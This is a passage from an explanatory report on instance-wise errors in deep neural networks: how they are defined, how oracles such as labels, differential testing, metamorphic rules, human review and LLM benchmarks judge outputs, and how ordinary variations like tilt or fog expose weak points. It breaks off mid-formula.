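# Instance-wise errors in deep neural networks and real-world failures without an attacker

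## What an instance-wise error is

An instance-wise error, also called a single-input error, is a wrong output that a deep neural network gives on one input, such as the label "airplane" for a photograph of a bird, or a steering angle that would take a car out of its lane on one frame of video. The term comes from software engineering, where researchers since about 2017 have tried to test neural networks as systematically as ordinary programs. In *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Tian (2021) distinguished instance-wise errors from group-level errors, which are patterns of error across a whole class or group of inputs. Tian observed that most work on testing networks had dealt only with instance-wise errors.

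### Networks, test sets and accuracy

A deep neural network is a function f that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as a label. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical network as successive layers of small computing units called neurons, with a number called a weight on each connection between two neurons. Each neuron combines the weighted values from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Developers choose the layout, and a training procedure sets the weights by comparing f(x) with the right answer on many examples and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the difference. Nobody writes a rule for telling birds from airplanes, so a wrong f(x) usually can't be traced to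 a faulty line of code.

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to measure how the finished network does on examples it wasn't trained on. All three sets typically come from the same initial collection.

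Write y for the right answer on input x. The error indicator e(x) records whether the network got that input wrong:

e(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ y, and e(x) = 0 if f(x) = y.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which f(x) = y, the definition that Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, also use. Each right answer contributes 1 − e(x) = 1 to the sum and each wrong answer contributes 0, so for a test set of n inputs

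accuracy = (1/n) Σ [1 − e(xᵢ)] = 1 − (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ).

Accuracy is therefore one minus the average of the error indicator. If a network mislabels 300 of 10,000 test pictures, the average of e is 0.03 and the accuracy is 97%. Each of the 300 mistakes is an instance-wise error. The accuracy would be the same whichever 300 pictures were mislabeled, even if all of them showed birds. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of error: an instance-wise error on one input, a group-wise error across certain classes, and a dataset-wise error, where overall accuracy is worse than expected.

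Test accuracy is also only an estimate. A user wants to know the average of e over all the inputs the network will receive. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls this average the risk and writes it as the probability that the network's answer differs from the true one on an input drawn at random from a given distribution. For photographs or road scenes nobody knows that distribution, and Byun and colleagues point out that test accuracy matches the true figure only when the test set is large enough and comes from the same population. Whether f(x) ≠ y for a single input, however, doesn't depend on where that input came from.

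When outputs are numbers, the indicator needs a tolerance, because a predicted steering angle rarely equals the recorded one exactly. Tian counts an angle as wrong when it misses by more than a threshold, which is a multiple of the model's mean squared error on unaltered images. With a smaller multiple, more outputs count as errors, although the network is unchanged. Even the plain formula for labels needs an oracle, meaning a label, a person or a rule that supplies y.

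### Two definitions in one thesis

Tian defines "instance-wise error" more than once, and the definitions are not equivalent. In the thesis's problem statement, the term means a network's misclassification of one specific input. In the survey of earlier work, it means an "inconsistent prediction across different semantic-preserving transformations of a given input". A semantic-preserving transformation is a change that doesn't alter the input's meaning, such as tilting a picture of a bird by a few degrees. Only the first definition requires knowing the right answer, because the second compares the network's outputs with one another.

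A figure in the thesis shows two photographs of birds, each at four angles, with the labels given by a well-trained ResNet, a common type of image network. The third row below shows an invented network that is wrong in the same way every time.

| Picture of a bird | Upright | +6° | +24° | −9° | Mistake on the upright picture? | Inconsistent across angles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian's first bird | bird | airplane | cat | dog | no | yes |
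| Tian's second bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | no | no |
| Invented case | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | yes | no |

In the invented case, the network gives the same wrong label at every rotation, so a tester who rotates the picture and compares labels will find no error. With Tian's first bird, the network labels the original photograph correctly but fails the consistency test. The two definitions also give different counts for the bird. Under the first definition there are three errors, one for each tilted picture, because each tilted picture is also an input. Under the second there is one error, which belongs to the upright picture and its variants as a group.

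If the tilt preserves the meaning and there is only one right label, "bird" and "cat" cannot both be right. Inconsistency therefore means that at least one output is a mistake, but it doesn't show which. A mistake doesn't imply that the outputs are inconsistent.

Diochnos and colleagues worked out the same difficulty formally, for inputs that somebody has altered. Let x be the original, x′ the altered version, h the classifier, and c(x) and c(x′) the true labels. They found three definitions in circulation, depending on what h(x′) is to differ from:

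- *Prediction change*: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the output has changed.
- *Corrupted instance*: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the output differs from the true label of the original.
- *Error region*: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the output is wrong for the altered input itself.

All three tests agree if the classifier was right on the original input and the alteration did not change the true label. If the classifier was wrong on the original, the tests can disagree. The invented network above never changes its prediction, yet it is wrong by the other two tests. The tests can also disagree when the alteration changes the true label, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. A network that outputs "6" both times passes the first two tests but misclassifies the rotated digit, while one that correctly changes its output to "9" fails both.

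Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees a misclassification in general. They show that the choice matters using a deliberately simple learning problem (rules of the form "all of these features are present"), where the definitions sometimes led to significantly different measures of robustness. The gap may not be as large for photographs, since small changes to a photograph seldom change what it shows. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition instead, because people rarely have labels for altered inputs, which usually makes the error-region test impossible.

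A year after the thesis, Zhong and colleagues, with Tian as joint first author, wrote that an instance-wise error happens when a network misclassifies semantic-preserving transformations of an input. This wording falls between the two earlier ones. It restores the comparison with the right answer but leaves unclear whether a mistake on an untouched photograph counts. From here on, this report uses "instance-wise error" in the broad sense of a wrong output on one particular input, which covers both the untouched photograph and the tilted one. Inconsistency is then a symptom that may help a tester find such an error.

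### Error, fault and failure

The standard terms for the causes and possible consequences of a wrong output date from 2004. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the proven or supposed cause of an error. The paper stresses that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

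Suppose a training set contains almost no foggy roads, which is a fault. On one foggy frame, the network returns a steering angle that is ten degrees off, which is an error. The error causes a failure if the car leaves its lane, but it has no further effect if the network returns a correct angle on the next frame, before the car has moved appreciably.

The literature does not always use these terms in this order. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the three terms lack consistent meanings across standards. She adopts an international vocabulary standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form it takes in the software, so the error comes before the fault. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, follow this usage. They call a programmer's mistake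 an error, which becomes a fault when the bad code runs, and the fault may lead to a failure.

Papers on testing networks often use these terms differently. *DeepGD* (2023), a method for choosing test inputs, equates the failure rate with the misprediction rate, and *CAFD* (2026) calls every mispredicted input "failure-causing". But *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) uses "failure" only for problems in the service that users receive, such as nonsensical text or an outage. A failure rate of 5% can therefore mean that a network mislabels one picture in twenty, or that a product is down part of the time. From here on, an error is a wrong output, a fault is its cause in the trained network or the training data, and a failure is a breakdown or harm in the system that uses the network.

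"Fault" remains the hardest of the three to define. In an ordinary program, a mismatch between the expected and actual output shows that there is a fault. Morovati and colleagues deny that the same inference works for a classifier. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that no trained network can guarantee complete accuracy, so some wrong labels are to be expected even when nothing went wrong in building and training it. A definition by Humbatova and colleagues, which *TopoMap* (2025) reports, is stricter and requires a human mistake during development or training. Under that definition, the 300 wrong labels in the earlier example might not involve a fault.

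Other researchers start from the errors. *CAFD* uses a procedure by Aghababaeyan and colleagues that turns each mispredicted image into a list of visual features, compresses the lists and groups the images into clusters. Each cluster counts as one fault, so that testers don't count the same problem repeatedly. In an example from *DeepGD*, a network mispredicts 70% of one small test set and 40% of another, yet the second set is more useful because repeated errors from one fault add little information. The method relies on the observation that errors within a cluster tend to share a root cause. The number of clusters is therefore an estimate of the number of faults, but it doesn't identify their causes, such as the missing foggy roads in the training data.

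### Which errors need an attacker

A network can make errors on inputs from very different sources. Tian's list includes original test cases, natural transformations, small calculated perturbations and physical attacks.

| Input | How it comes about | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test case | Somebody collects it and leaves it unaltered | No |
| Natural variation | Rain, blur, rotation, a misspelling or another change that occurs in ordinary use | No |
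| Adversarial example made by calculation | Somebody searches for a small change that makes the output wrong | Yes |
| Physical attack | Somebody alters a real object, such as a road sign, so that the network misreads it | Yes |

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. When the attacker calculates the change, they look for an altered input x′ that changes the network's output while staying within a distance δ of the original input x, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ. The limit δ is small enough that a person would hardly notice the difference. Researchers also make such inputs for testing, but Tian cautions that they may not exist in reality.

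The term used for an input does not reliably show where the input came from. Tian lists natural transformations among "adversarial" test cases in one place, but elsewhere stresses that natural variants can occur in the field without an active adversary. Byun and colleagues explain that "natural adversarial examples" are real-world inputs that a network happens to get wrong. Some cases are mixed. Rotation is a natural variation, but a tester who tries every angle and keeps the worst one has made a selection that would not occur in ordinary use.

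Byun and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters. A network that mistakes a mule for a donkey has understandably confused two similar animals. A network that mistakes a donkey for a cat after somebody has perturbed the image has a different problem, and a developer would test for it differently. Byun and colleagues criticize many papers on testing for blurring the two, and add that nobody knows whether networks that resist adversarial examples also tend to perform well when there is no adversary.

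The indicator e(x) equals 1 in all these cases. We cannot tell from the wrong output alone whether an attacker was present, because that depends on the history of the input.

The same is true of the public failures that researchers cite as reasons for testing. Tian opens with crashes of self-driving cars and argues that better testing could have prevented them. In response, the thesis offers DeepTest, a tool that looks for instance-wise errors in steering networks. Tian uses separate cases for group-level errors, such as a photo application's offensive labels for dark-skinned people, and relates only this kind of error to "many real-world notorious errors without malicious attackers". But the wrong output behind a crash report or news story may be an isolated mistake or the only visible case of a pattern, so the report alone may not show which kind of error occurred.

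## How an output is judged to be wrong

The error indicator e(x) is easy to write down but often hard to calculate, because it requires the right answer y. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A person can label a photograph of a bird in seconds, but Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore* that even a security professional will have trouble classifying a possible malware file without running it. In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues observed that nobody can write down the correct steering for every road scene, since that would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

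Testers of neural networks mostly use four oracles: a stored label, a second network, a rule about how outputs may change, and a person who looks at the result. Any of them can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output, or miss an error by accepting a wrong one.

### Labels

A label is an answer that somebody attached to the input beforehand. Write ỹ for the stored label and y, as before, for the right answer. The oracle compares f(x) with ỹ and reports an error if they differ. This works as long as ỹ = y. When the stored label is wrong, the verdict depends on what the network happens to answer:

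| Stored label | Network's output | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Error | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Error | No (false alarm) |
| Wrong | Same as the stored label | Correct | No (missed error) |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Error | Yes, by luck |

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first ran a trained model over each set and looked for examples where its probabilities favored a class other than the stored label. A statistical method called confident learning used these probabilities to estimate how many labels were wrong, and flagged that many of the most suspicious examples. Five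 crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example (or, for two very large sets, each example in a random sample). The label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated rate of label errors averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. ImageNet, a large set of photographs long used to compare image classifiers, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or 5.83%. These figures are minimums because the workers checked only labels that the algorithm had flagged.

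The 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as wrong include several kinds of case. For 1,428 of them, about half, most workers preferred the replacement that the algorithm had proposed. For 597, most thought that both labels applied, and for 293, most thought that neither did. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

A few percent of wrong labels matter much more when a network is nearly perfect than when it gets a quarter of its inputs wrong. Suppose that 330 of 10,000 test pictures have wrong labels. A network that classifies every picture correctly will be marked wrong on those 330, and its measured accuracy will be 96.7%. A network that matches every label, including the wrong ones, will score 100% while making 330 mistakes.

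The second network is plausible, because Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks tended to reproduce systematic labeling mistakes. On the mislabeled examples, larger networks scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected labels. This didn't change the networks' ranking on the full test sets as they stand. On ImageNet with corrected labels, however, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabeled examples rose by 6%.

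In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that one good network seemed to make on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, to find out how many were not really mistakes. Earlier reviewers had recorded several acceptable labels for a photograph where more than one applied, so either "desk" or "computer mouse" could be accepted for a picture of a desk with a mouse on it. The network, which had three billion parameters, still made 676 apparent mistakes.

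A panel of five reviewed 676 of a network's answers. Every panelist assessed the 221 answers that no earlier reviewer had considered, and the panel discussed any case on which they weren't unanimous. The network had answered "taxi" for one photograph of a car whose yellow color was the only obvious sign that it was a taxi. The panel identified a landmark bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same car model and license plate design, so they ruled that the network was right.

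The panel removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) because the network's answer was acceptable, the picture was too unclear to decide, or the stored label was itself wrong or doubtful. The network's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Vasudevan and colleagues rated 155 of the 378 remaining mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. These made up about 40% of the remaining mistakes and 23% of the original 676. In one major mistake, the network called a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The minor mistakes included confusions between similar breeds of dog.

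The 44% figure comes from a very accurate network on a heavily studied test set. The panel got a similar result for a second strong network, where 92 of 198 previously unreviewed answers were correct or had problematic labels. A weaker network makes more real mistakes, so false alarms would presumably be a smaller share of the answers counted as errors.

The review could also only raise the measured accuracy, because the panel looked only at photographs where the network disagreed with the label. It could correct false alarms but couldn't find missed errors, which occur when the network agrees with a wrong label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which means even 97.9% may be too high.

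### Differential testing

Labels are available only for inputs that somebody has already examined. Differential testing doesn't need labels. It runs several networks on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Software engineers had long tested compilers this way, by giving the same program to several of them. Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in DeepXplore, a tool that also searches for inputs that make the networks disagree.

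DeepXplore needs at least two networks that perform the same task, and a supply of unlabelled inputs called seeds. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, such as "car".
2. It picks one of the networks, j, at random.
3. It calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect an objective (given below), and moves the input a small step in the direction that increases it.
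4. It restricts the step so that the new input stays realistic, for example by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until network j disagrees with the others, and saves the input.

The objective is

J(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The sum is large when the other networks still answer "car". The term with the minus sign rewards a low probability of "car" in network j, and the constant λ₁ sets how much this counts. In the last term, f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Raising it increases neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, which a later section takes up.

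Suppose three networks each give the seed a 0.9 probability of being a car. With λ₁ = 1, and leaving out the neuron term, J = 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. After some steps the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.8 and, for network j, 0.3, giving J = 1.3. If network j now gives "face" the highest probability, DeepXplore has found a disagreement.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks. They gave DeepXplore 2,000 seeds per network and counted the inputs that produced a disagreement:

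| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car (Udacity driving data) | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 for each network |

The table counts disagreements, which Pei and colleagues call erroneous behaviors. Like one network's inconsistent labels, a disagreement doesn't show which output is wrong. If the input has more than one right answer, as an image of an unbaked bagel might, none of the outputs has to be wrong. The counts also don't measure how many separate problems there are. Pei and colleagues note that anyone can slightly alter an image that causes a disagreement to produce many more with the same root cause.

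The Android result is more certain than the others because DeepXplore could only add entries to an app's manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, among other things. It couldn't change the app's code or remove a permission, so a malicious app remained malicious, and a network that began to classify it as harmless was wrong.

For the other tasks, Pei and colleagues suggest a majority vote to decide which network erred. They tried this on the digit networks by adding 100 generated images, labelled by vote, to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of randomly selected or adversarial images. So the votes were good enough to be useful for digits, which people and networks both classify easily.

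A vote can't reveal a mistake that all the networks make, because DeepXplore then has no disagreement to find. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it minor because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That argument would be strong if the networks' mistakes were also statistically independent. Three networks that each get 4% of inputs wrong would then all be wrong on only 64 inputs in a million (0.04³).

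Networks built by different people can fail on the same pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues cite work by Mania and colleagues, who found that the predictions of different ImageNet networks were more alike than they would be if the networks made mistakes independently. Vasudevan and colleagues also found shared mistakes in their own data. They ran three other strong networks, chosen for their different training methods and data, on the 155 photographs where their first network had made a major mistake. On 68 of the 155, or 44%, at least two of the three also made a major mistake.

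Differential testing would not fail at quite this rate, because the tester still sees a disagreement when the networks give different wrong answers. But when two of three networks share a wrong answer, a majority vote marks the correct one as wrong. According to other work that Vasudevan and colleagues cite, training on larger and more varied data can make networks' mistakes more diverse, so the choice of networks affects how many errors a tester will miss.

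DeepXplore's search for disagreements can also fail when the networks are too similar. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on sets that differed in one example out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when the sets differed in 100 examples.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who has only one network can compare its outputs on related inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output may change when the input changes in a known way. Tian and colleagues give the example of a program p that adds two numbers, for which p(a, b) should equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0). A tester can check this without knowing any of the correct sums.

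DeepTest applies such rules to networks that steer a car from camera images. It starts with real frames from a driving dataset, each with the steering angle that a human driver chose, and alters them in nine ways:

- changing the brightness or the contrast;
- shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the image;
- blurring it;
- adding artificial fog or rain.

Light rain shouldn't change where the road goes, so the simplest relation would require the same steering angle before and after. Tian and colleagues rejected this as too strict. A car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles, and the rule would produce a large number of false alarms. They therefore allowed a margin based on how accurate the network was to begin with. Let θ̂ᵢ be the human driver's angle for frame i, θₒᵢ the network's angle for the original frame, and θₜᵢ its angle for the altered frame. The network's mean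 squared error on the n original frames is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)²,

and DeepTest reports an error on the altered frame when

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² > λ · MSE.

The multiple λ is the tester's choice, and is unrelated to the λ₁ and λ₂ in DeepXplore.

The rule compares the altered frame's angle with the human driver's angle, so DeepTest still needs a label for each seed, but the tester doesn't have to label the altered frames. Unlike a pure consistency test, this comparison also catches a steering network that is badly wrong in the same way on both the original and the rainy frame.

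The network Rambo came second in a public competition for steering networks and has an MSE of 0.05. The dataset's angles run from −25° to +25°, and the networks divide them by 25, so outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the human driver steered at +2°, or 0.08, and Rambo returns −9°, or −0.36, after DeepTest adds rain, the squared deviation is (0.08 + 0.36)² = 0.1936. With λ = 3, the limit is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, and DeepTest reports an error. With λ = 5, the limit is 0.25, and the same output passes, although it is 11° off and steers in the opposite direction from the driver.

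A less accurate network is also allowed a wider margin of error. Epoch, which came sixth in the competition, has an MSE of 0.10. With λ = 5, Rambo may miss the driver's angle by 12.5° and Epoch by 17.7°, so an output 15° off counts as an error for Rambo but not for Epoch. This makes error counts hard to compare between networks.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, Rambo, Epoch and Chauffeur, and reported how the number of errors changed with λ. The last column gives the sums of their figures.

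| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The total number of errors falls by more than 90% between λ = 1 and λ = 10. Almost all the errors from simple changes, such as blur and brightness, disappear. Many of the fog errors remain, so in those cases the network's angle must have been far from the driver's.

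Tian and colleagues' main result, using λ = 5, is 6,339 errors. Of these, 4,112 (65%) came from one network, Rambo, under one kind of change, fog, so it would be misleading to read the total as thousands of separate defects.

All the authors reviewed the reported errors by hand and judged that 130 of the 6,339, or about 2%, were false alarms because the steering was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. The low rate is partly due to the generous margin at λ = 5, which also lets more wrong outputs go unreported. A review of reported errors can't show how many.

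Another source of false alarms is an alteration that changes the right answer. Rotating a frame by 30° may well call for a different steering angle. For the simple changes, DeepTest therefore keeps only those settings under which the network's average error stays close to its original value:

|MSE(altered) − MSE(original)| ≤ ε.

The table above uses ε = 0.03 for the simple changes. This filter removes many unfair tests, but it may remove fair ones too. If a moderate blur made a network steer badly on most frames, the average error would rise and DeepTest would discard the blur, just as it discards a rotation that changes the right angle. Tian and colleagues didn't apply the filter to fog or rain, which they assumed leave the right angle unchanged, or to combined changes, because they couldn't single out one change within a combination.

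That assumption is about real weather, but the images simulate weather with Photoshop filters. Tian and colleagues concede that these exact images may not occur in reality, because the sun's position and the size and angle of raindrops vary unpredictably.

### People

A person can judge an altered or invented image directly. This matters most for test generators, which are programs that produce new images until a classifier appears to get one wrong. These programs usually treat the label an image started with as still correct. But the image may have become invalid, meaning that people no longer recognize it as belonging to the task, like a scribble among handwritten digits. Or it may be valid but need a different label, like a 6 that becomes a 9 when turned upside down.

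*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five test generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators, which are programs that check whether an image is valid. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images didn't always keep their expected label. A tester therefore can't be sure the classifier is wrong when it gives a valid image a label other than the expected one.

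A later study allows a more exact count. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of image generator: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. All three build an image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a small change to the vector can alter the image's style, pose or color.

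The search started from a picture that the classifier got right. It made 25 variants of the latent vector, kept the most promising, combined and altered them at random, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. To rank the pictures, it used

fitness(x) = (score of the expected class) − (highest score of any other class).

The fitness falls below zero when the classifier prefers another class, and the search then stops. Two people next looked at each resulting picture and chose the class that it showed, or said that it showed none. Maryam and colleagues counted a picture as valid only if both assessors assigned it to some class. They also recorded how many of the valid pictures had kept the original label. Adding up their results across generators and settings gives the following:

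| Task | Reported misclassifications | Valid | Valid, with label kept | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 338 | 203 | 103 | 30% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 379 | 132 | 54 | 14% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 351 | 173 | 84 | 24% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 371 | 320 | 149 | 40% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 380 | 349 | 244 | 64% |
| All | 1,819 | 1,177 | 634 | 35% |

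People confirmed about a third of the reported errors. Another 543 pictures were valid but no longer matched their label, so the classifier's answer may have been right. The remaining 642 were invalid or the assessors disagreed about them. The share of errors confirmed also depended heavily on the generator. Reviewers confirmed 128 of the 144 misclassified pizza pictures produced by diffusion models, but only nine of the 115 misclassified pictures of animals and vehicles produced by generative adversarial networks.

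These results measure something different from DeepTest's much better false-alarm rate of 2%. DeepTest adds a known change to a real frame and leaves the road in place. A search through latent vectors can turn one object into another, and it continues until the classifier's output changes. The judges also differed, since DeepTest's developers reviewed their own tool and Maryam and colleagues hired outsiders through a crowdsourcing platform.

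People also make mistakes when they judge outputs. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their first network with the best of several trained human labellers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The person scored 97.4% and the network 97.8%. The person did better than the network on objects (99.0% against 98.1%) but scored only 95.4% on animals and other organisms. Someone who checks the network's dog breed labels may therefore introduce more mistakes than they correct.

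Discussion helps reviewers judge outputs. In a fair number of cases, one member of Vasudevan's panel noticed evidence that the others had overlooked, and the panel changed its verdict. The panel also avoided crowd workers, because non-experts find the remaining ImageNet mistakes hard to judge. Few testers could put this much work into reviewing thousands of generated images.

### Answers in free text

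A large language model is a deep neural network that produces text, and its answers rarely have to match one exact string. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are both right. The test for a correct output therefore changes from f(x) = y to f(x) ∈ A(x), where A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to the prompt x. Nobody can list that set when the prompt is a request to summarize a report.

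Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, avoid this problem by restricting what counts as an answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several common methods. Question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU use multiple choice, so the oracle is again a stored label. Coding benchmarks run the program the model wrote. Benchmarks for assistants, such as GAIA, check whether the model completed a whole task. Running a program catches many mistakes, but a faulty program may still pass if the tests don't exercise the faulty part, and a correct program may fail if the tests check for something that wasn't in the question.

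Faulty questions and answer keys in language model benchmarks cause the same problem as wrong labels in ImageNet. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimize label errors and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025 still made mistakes on simple tasks in these benchmarks, including elementary-level math word problems.

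Vendrow and colleagues argue that label errors had hidden such failures. To see how this can happen, suppose that a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 15 of which have a wrong answer key, and that every model loses a point on all 15. If a weak model also makes 100 genuine mistakes, faulty questions account for 13% of the 115 mistakes counted against it. If a strong model makes only five genuine mistakes, they account for 75% of its 20. The share due to faulty questions therefore rises as models improve, even if the questions stay the same. A reader who knows that the benchmark contains some bad questions may dismiss all 20 of the strong model's counted mistakes as noise and overlook the five real errors.

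Language models add a difficulty that image classifiers usually don't have. They normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Each output is still either acceptable or not, but the question now has an error probability:

p(x) = P(f(x) ∉ A(x)).

If a model answers input x wrongly with probability p(x) = 0.1, a single run will miss the error nine times out of ten. Ten independent runs have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one wrong answer.

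Developers have often published one score per model for each benchmark, which can hide how much a model's answers vary between runs. A model that always fails the same 10% of the questions and one that fails each question on 10% of its runs will both score about 90%. A user could learn to avoid the questions that the first model gets wrong, but would have to check every answer from the second.

When there is no answer key, errors can also be detected by running the model repeatedly and checking for incompatible answers. This is differential testing with a single network, and it likewise misses errors that the model makes in the same way every time.

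## Errors under ordinary variation in the input

A network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a slight tilt, a little fog or a change of file format, all of which occur without an attacker. Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. Training moves the boundaries between regions until most training images lie on the right side, but this does not guarantee that every recognizable version of an image lies on the same side as the original. If a picture of a bird lies close to the boundary with "airplane", a tilt of a few degrees can move it across, while the same tilt leaves the label of a more typical bird unchanged.

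Test accuracy measures only whether each test image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, not how far it is from that boundary. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore make very different numbers of errors when the camera tilts or the weather changes.

### Weak points

In a study called DeepRobust, which forms a chapter of the 2021 thesis, Tian measured the effect of small variations separately for each image. A ResNet had given one of the two birds described earlier four different labels at four angles, but had labelled the other correctly every time. Tian calls the natural variants of an image its neighbors and defines

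neighbor accuracy = (correct answers on the image and its neighbors) / (1 + number of neighbors).

An image is a weak point for a network if its neighbor accuracy falls below a cutoff. Tian tried cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.50. The stable bird has a neighbor accuracy of 1, while the unstable bird has a neighbor accuracy of 0.49, so it is a weak point at either cutoff.

For image classifiers, Tian made 50 neighbors of each image by randomly rotating it by up to 30° in either direction and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. Each neighbor kept the original image's label as its correct answer. Tian tested three network designs on each of three datasets, and the ranges below span the results for the three designs. Tian labels the first dataset CIFAR-100 in the tables but describes the images of CIFAR-10.

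| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Average neighbor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 89.0–90.6% | 68.5–75.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.5–95.3% | 78.1–81% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.4–93.6% | 61.1–64.2% |

These errors were concentrated in some images. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbor accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.50. The networks mislabelled at most 11% of the unaltered images, so at least 31% of the images fell below 0.75 even though the network labelled the original correctly. These rates come from a test in which a 25° tilt was as likely as a 2° tilt, which may not be true in use.

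Weakness depends on the image as well as the network. Neighbor accuracy differed by less than 0.2 between any two of the networks for 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, 76% of the clothing images, and 81% of the house-number images. Replacing one network with another will therefore often leave the same images weak.

Tian then checked whether weak points lie near the boundaries between classes. The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, from which the last layer picks the label. Tian took the median feature vector of each class as its center and calculated, for each image,

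r = (distance to the center of its own class) / (distance to the nearest other center).

A value of r near 1 means the image lies about as close to another class as to its own. For the ResNet trained on house numbers, r averaged 1.05 for weak points at the 0.50 cutoff and 0.29 for the other images. The gap was much smaller for a design called VGG (1.00 against 0.98) but still statistically significant.

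Calculating an image's neighbor accuracy requires the right answer, so Tian built two detectors that estimate whether a new, unlabelled image is weak. The white-box detector needs access to the inside of the network. Tian measured neighbor accuracy for the training images, marked each one as weak or strong, and trained a separate four-layer network to predict the mark from the feature vector.

The black-box detector needs only the network's answers. It makes 15 neighbors of the new image, collects their labels and calculates

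S = Σ pᵢ²,

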